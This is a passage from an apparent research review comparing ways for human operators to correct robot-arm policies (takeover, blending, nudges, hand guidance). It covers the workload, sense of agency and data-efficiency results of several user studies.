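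For each mode, the study would report:

- total attended time, divided into watching, correcting, resetting and failed attempts
- the number and length of corrections, with the rule for when one starts and ends
- the size of the operator's input, and the force when they push on the arm
- all six NASA-TLX ratings, collected right after each mode, plus tiredness in the arm and hand
- performance on a second task, together with late corrections and missed errors
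- each operator's own results, experience and practice time

Each operator should use every mode, in a balanced order and with the same device where possible. If nudges and takeovers use the same handle, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, a third condition with takeovers on a leader arm would show how much of the difference in effort comes from the device.

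## What each mode costs the operator

Published studies measure only some of the items on that list. One of the most complete is the user study of SAPS by Zhou and colleagues. The same people used takeover, two kinds of blending and ordinary teleoperation, and rated the workload of each.

### Takeover and blending on the same robot

In teleoperation, the person drove the robot for the whole task without the policy. In the other three modes, a pretrained VLA drove until the person touched the controls. Takeover then gave the person full control, and equal blending averaged the two commands. Agreement-based blending set the policy's share from the angle θ between the commands:

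α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

When the operator's and the policy's commands are 45° apart, the policy keeps 99% of the control. Its share falls to 50% at right angles and to 5% at 120°, so the operator gets most of the control only by pushing partly against the policy's command. BlenDAgger already gives the operator nearly all the control at right angles.

Fourteen people aged 18 to 37, whose experience with robots varied widely, used a gamepad. The simulated tasks were putting cups on plates and objects in drawers. The real-world tasks, which 13 of the 14 completed, were stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. Everyone made three attempts at each task in each mode, without being told which mode was active. The workload scores are raw NASA-TLX, on a scale from 0 to 100.

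| Mode | Success, simulated | Success, real | Workload, simulated | Workload, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based blending | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

On the real robot, people succeeded more often with all three shared modes than with teleoperation, and found them less demanding. Takeover got 6 of the 13 first-place votes, equal blending 4, agreement-based blending 3 and teleoperation none. (The exact counts are uncertain. Most of the real-robot success rates fit 84 trials, as if 14 people had taken part, and not the 78 that 13 people would have completed.)

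In simulation, agreement-based blending got 7 of 14 first-place votes and takeover got 6. Equal blending was no better than teleoperation on success or workload. Zhou and colleagues think this is probably because one task required steady motion against the policy. Commands have a maximum size, so if the policy and the operator both command full speed in opposite directions, an equal blend leaves the robot standing still.

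Zhou and colleagues tested each mode only against teleoperation, not against the other modes, so the workload columns are not a reliable ranking. On the real robot, the three shared modes scored within 5 points of each other, while the standard deviation between people was 12 to 19 points. The differences are too small to show that takeover is easier than blending. In simulation, equal blending scored more than 20 points worse than the other two, a gap that is probably real although nobody tested it. The paper's headline figure for simulation, a 20.8% reduction in workload, averages all three shared modes and so does not show this difference.

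Teleoperation was also at a disadvantage. People watched the real robot through a webcam and had 50 seconds per attempt, which ended early if they knocked anything over. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the time limit for expert operators in a separate simulated benchmark, success with teleoperation rose from 47% to 87%. NASA-TLX scores include people's ratings of their own performance, so someone who fails two attempts out of three will probably report a heavier load for that reason alone.

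On the real robot, people were actively steering 43% to 45% of the time, whichever shared mode they used. In simulation, the share was lowest with takeover (32%) and highest with equal blending (47%). Nobody retrained the policy on these corrections, so the study doesn't show which mode gives the best training data.

### Moving the arm by hand

In *DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people reported a lower workload when they pushed a robot arm around by hand than when they steered it with a handheld device. The operator's left hand moves the arm by a handle at its wrist, while motors cancel the arm's weight. A webcam tracks the right hand, and the robot's fingers copy it.

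Ten people who were new to the system used it for five tasks, including pulling a block out of a Jenga tower and wiping a whiteboard. They also used two remote interfaces: TeleDex, which tracks a phone in the operator's hand, and AnyTeleop, which tracks the hand with a camera. Each person had 11 minutes of working time per interface.

| | Guiding by hand | TeleDex | AnyTeleop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
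| Successful demonstrations, all ten people | 481 | 151 | 28 |
| Overall workload | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.81 |
| Physical demand | 3.23 | 2.72 | 2.62 |

The overall figure is an adapted raw NASA-TLX score, and lower scores mean less workload. Both differences in overall workload are unlikely to be due to chance. Mental demand was 1.77, compared with 3.19 for TeleDex, and frustration was 1.47, compared with 2.79. These reductions outweighed the extra physical demand.

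The participants in Kim and colleagues' study were recording demonstrations, not correcting a policy, so nothing was driving the arm while they held it, and no spring pulled it back to a planned path. This makes guiding the arm more like a hand-guided takeover than like the nudges of Xu and colleagues. The two remote interfaces also had tracking errors and delays, and the study didn't include a motorised leader arm, which would have been a stronger competitor.

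Two smaller studies of demonstrations found the same trade-off between mental and physical effort. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught three tasks using hand guidance, a joystick and hand gestures. Wrapping a cable around a fixture took 24 seconds with hand guidance and 65 with the joystick. On a seven-point scale, mental demand averaged 1.7 for hand guidance and 3.9 for the joystick, though the joystick was the least physically demanding of the three methods. The joystick also gave the most reliable recordings on the easiest task, picking up a peg, where the gripper hardly had to rotate.

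In *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025), 12 people rated hand guidance as less mentally demanding and less frustrating than a virtual-reality controller or a SpaceMouse. Yet most said they would choose a remote method for collecting data on a large scale. Hand guidance was the most physically tiring method, and the study's version of it also required replaying every recording on the robot.

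Ratings from a short session may not predict what people would want to do all day. Corrections need less pushing than demonstrations because the policy produces much of the motion. But someone who corrects by hand has to stand within reach of a moving robot the whole time, even when they have nothing to do.

### When people would rather keep control

Zhou and colleagues also took SAPS to the home of a man with quadriplegia, who used his shoulders to operate it through large joysticks and buttons. He had long experience of controlling robot arms. With the shared modes, he succeeded as often on the real robot as he did with teleoperation, and he was 15.5% faster. He still rated teleoperation as the least demanding, at 27.5, against 36.7 for takeover, 40.0 for agreement-based blending and 44.2 for equal blending. He also ranked it first, both on the real robot and in simulation. He hadn't been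 trained on the shared modes, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

He is one person, but an older and larger study suggests the same thing. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, chose how much a robot arm helped them. The arm blended its own command with the person's, and its share rose with its confidence about the target. People tried several levels of help, then asked for "more" or "less" until they were satisfied.

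Each person did this for two tasks, for a total of 34 rounds. In 7 rounds, the person's chosen setting was slower than the maximum assistance they had already tried. In 14, it required more switching between the joystick's modes, each of which controls only some of the arm's directions. The 7 slower rounds are weak evidence because chance alone could produce around that many. The team counted a setting as slower if it was behind by one standard error, based on about three trials per setting. Better evidence is that the uninjured participants asked for less help on their second task even though their performance then got worse. The participants with injuries asked for more help.

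In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) measured the sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, which may be what people are protecting. Twenty-four people used a joystick to bring a robot arm to an object, while the robot blended in its own command to go straight there. The robot's share of the command was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and people didn't know which. They then rated statements such as whether the arm had moved as if "obeying my will".

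As the robot's share of control rose, its paths got shorter and people felt less in control. Attempts with a stronger sense of agency tended to have longer paths (correlation 0.52). But in some attempts with a high robot share, the robot stayed close to the shortest path and people still felt neutral or better about their control.

The participants then used a dial to set the robot's share of control themselves. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of the 192 attempts, near full autonomy in about 20%, and fully manual in 5%. These figures may not reflect a preference for an even split, because the dial started at 0.5 and participants didn't touch it during the task in two-thirds of the attempts. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point may have influenced people.

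They also propose a measure of agency that a robot could compute as it moves: the angle between the motion the person commanded and the motion the robot made. In a takeover, that angle is close to zero. In the card-and-slot example, an operator who commands 1 mm to the right in an equal blend gets a motion 63° away from that command, because the policy is still descending. A 1 mm nudge to the right produces the same angle. But operators who know they are only adding to the policy's motion may not feel overruled by the policy, and this would be worth testing.

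These results may not apply directly to corrections. In Collier and colleagues' experiment, the robot always had the right target, so giving it more control improved the motion. An operator corrects a policy because it is wrong, so giving the robot a large share of control at that moment is likely to harm both the motion and the operator's sense of control.

Operators can feel less in control when they have more manual control. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) had 30 healthy adults direct simulated kitchen robots with eye movements and brain signals. Participants rated their sense of agency lowest in the mode with the most manual control. Brain signals recorded from the scalp are noisy, so the system often misreads commands. In that mode, people also had to repeat their commands after every failed grasp, while the more automated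 modes retried at least once on their own. An operator with a poor input device could have the same experience during a takeover.

Experience also matters, and can make assistance less helpful. In *AssistDLO* (2026), on handling cables and similar flexible objects, experts reported more effort and less success when the system adjusted their motion without regard to context than when it gave help that left the motion to them. Novices were more willing to follow the guidance, though newcomers may still need time to get used to it. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), on controlling two robot arms, the average reported mental workload on the first task was 4.3 in the group without assistance, and 5.9 and 6.2 in two groups with it. On the second task the averages were much closer, at 7.4, 7.9 and 8.0. Each group had different people, and the study only describes the differences, but a short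 session could easily make a shared mode look harder than it would be after a week.

### Few studies of nudges

None of these studies asked people to compare nudges with takeovers. Studies that do so with a group of participants and a workload measure are hard to find and may not exist. *Hand-in-the-Loop* reports times for its two operators but not how hard they found the work. Xu and colleagues base their case for nudges on the policies they trained.

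The closest evidence on directional advice is earlier work, cited by Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, which found that giving it was less mentally demanding than demonstrating. Smith and colleagues compared blending with takeover in a study of novices and found that blending made data collection faster, but their workload result was inconclusive. The burden that nudges and directions place on the operator therefore has to be inferred from how the modes work and from studies of other questions.

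### Physical effort, attention and skill

Physical effort depends more on the device than on the mode. Taking over with a gamepad requires almost no force, while taking over by hand means moving the whole arm. With a sprung handle, the force depends on the size of the error. Directional advice requires many key presses but no other physical effort.

None of the modes saves much attention as long as someone has to watch for errors. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people steered less than half the time but had to watch the whole time. The modes probably differ more during a correction. In a takeover, the operator has to control every part of the motion at once. With a nudge, the operator attends to one error but also has to keep track of what the policy is doing. In a blend whose weight changes from moment to moment, the operator may also have to work out how much of the motion is theirs.

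Takeover requires the most skill because the operator has to do the difficult part of the task through the device, though a better device can replace some of that skill. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yan, Gongye and colleagues, 2026), the robot had to put a disk on a pole with 2 mm to spare. With the leader arm's normal settings, the operator succeeded only about 40% of the time. The team then changed the scale so that the robot moved half as far as the operator's hand instead of twice as far. The typical sideways error while lining up fell from 6.5 mm to 2.4 mm, and the corrections succeeded more often.

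Skilled operators also need to do less. In a simulated test with ten tasks, an expert using Zhou and colleagues' shared modes gave input on 11% to 30% of steps and succeeded at least 92% of the time. The main study used different tasks, so comparing the expert with its 14 participants gives only a rough idea of how much skill matters. In Ai and colleagues' mug-hanging study, the three operators also differed in how much they had to steer, but the gap between them narrowed over the three rounds.

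Nudges and directional advice require less skill when the policy already has most of the motion right. The skill that blending requires is less clear. Smith and colleagues' results with novices suggest that blending may lower the skill needed to produce useful data, even if it doesn't make the robot easier to steer.

### Seconds per point of improvement

An operator's time correcting a robot is worthwhile only if the policy improves, and Yan and colleagues' results let us estimate this directly for takeovers. Their leader arm follows the robot while the policy controls it, and works with robot arms of different shapes. They compared it with a keyboard and a virtual-reality controller on two real-world tasks, sorting three coloured cubes into containers and putting the disk on the pole.

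Each base policy learned from 25 demonstrations. The team then added either 25 more demonstrations or 25 corrections made with one of the devices, and tested each policy 50 times. Dividing the collection time by the gain in success gives the seconds of collection per percentage point:

| Data added | Cubes: success | Cubes: seconds per point | Disk: success | Disk: seconds per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
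| None | 24% | – | 54% | – |
| Demonstrations | 40% | 77 | 60% | 79 |
| Takeovers, keyboard | 48% | 14 | 66% | 22 |
| Takeovers, virtual reality | 62% | 7 | 74% | 17 |
| Takeovers, leader arm | 64% | 6 | 86% | 7 |

Takeovers look about 4 to 12 times as efficient as demonstrations, depending on the device and the task, but part of that difference is an artefact of how time was measured. The leader-arm corrections on the cube task took about 10 seconds each, while a full demonstration took 49, so the correction times seem to leave out the time spent watching the policy. If each correction had needed its own full-length run, the operator would have spent as long watching and correcting as giving demonstrations. The leader arm would then have taken about 31 seconds per point for the cubes and 15 for the disk. That is still less than half the time for demonstrations, though the demonstration figure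 of 79 seconds per point is very uncertain because it rests on a gain of three successes in 50 trials.

The choice of device mattered most on the disk task, which requires precision. On that task, the leader arm's advantage over the keyboard is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the virtual-reality controller, 43 successes to 37, could be. On the cube task, the leader arm and the controller were one success apart. Yan and colleagues did not use a workload questionnaire, and every correction was a takeover, so the experiment does not show how much the other modes would burden the operator.

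The closest we have to a comparison across modes is Xu and colleagues' experiment, which used 50 episodes of each kind of correction. Each point of improvement took 0.8 episodes of nudges or 3.3 of takeovers on book flipping, and 1.0 or 2.5 on the belt task. If an episode takes about as long in both modes, takeovers could need two to four times as much operator time as nudges for the same improvement on tasks like these. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the experiment, and it counts episodes because the team didn't report how long the operator spent on each one.
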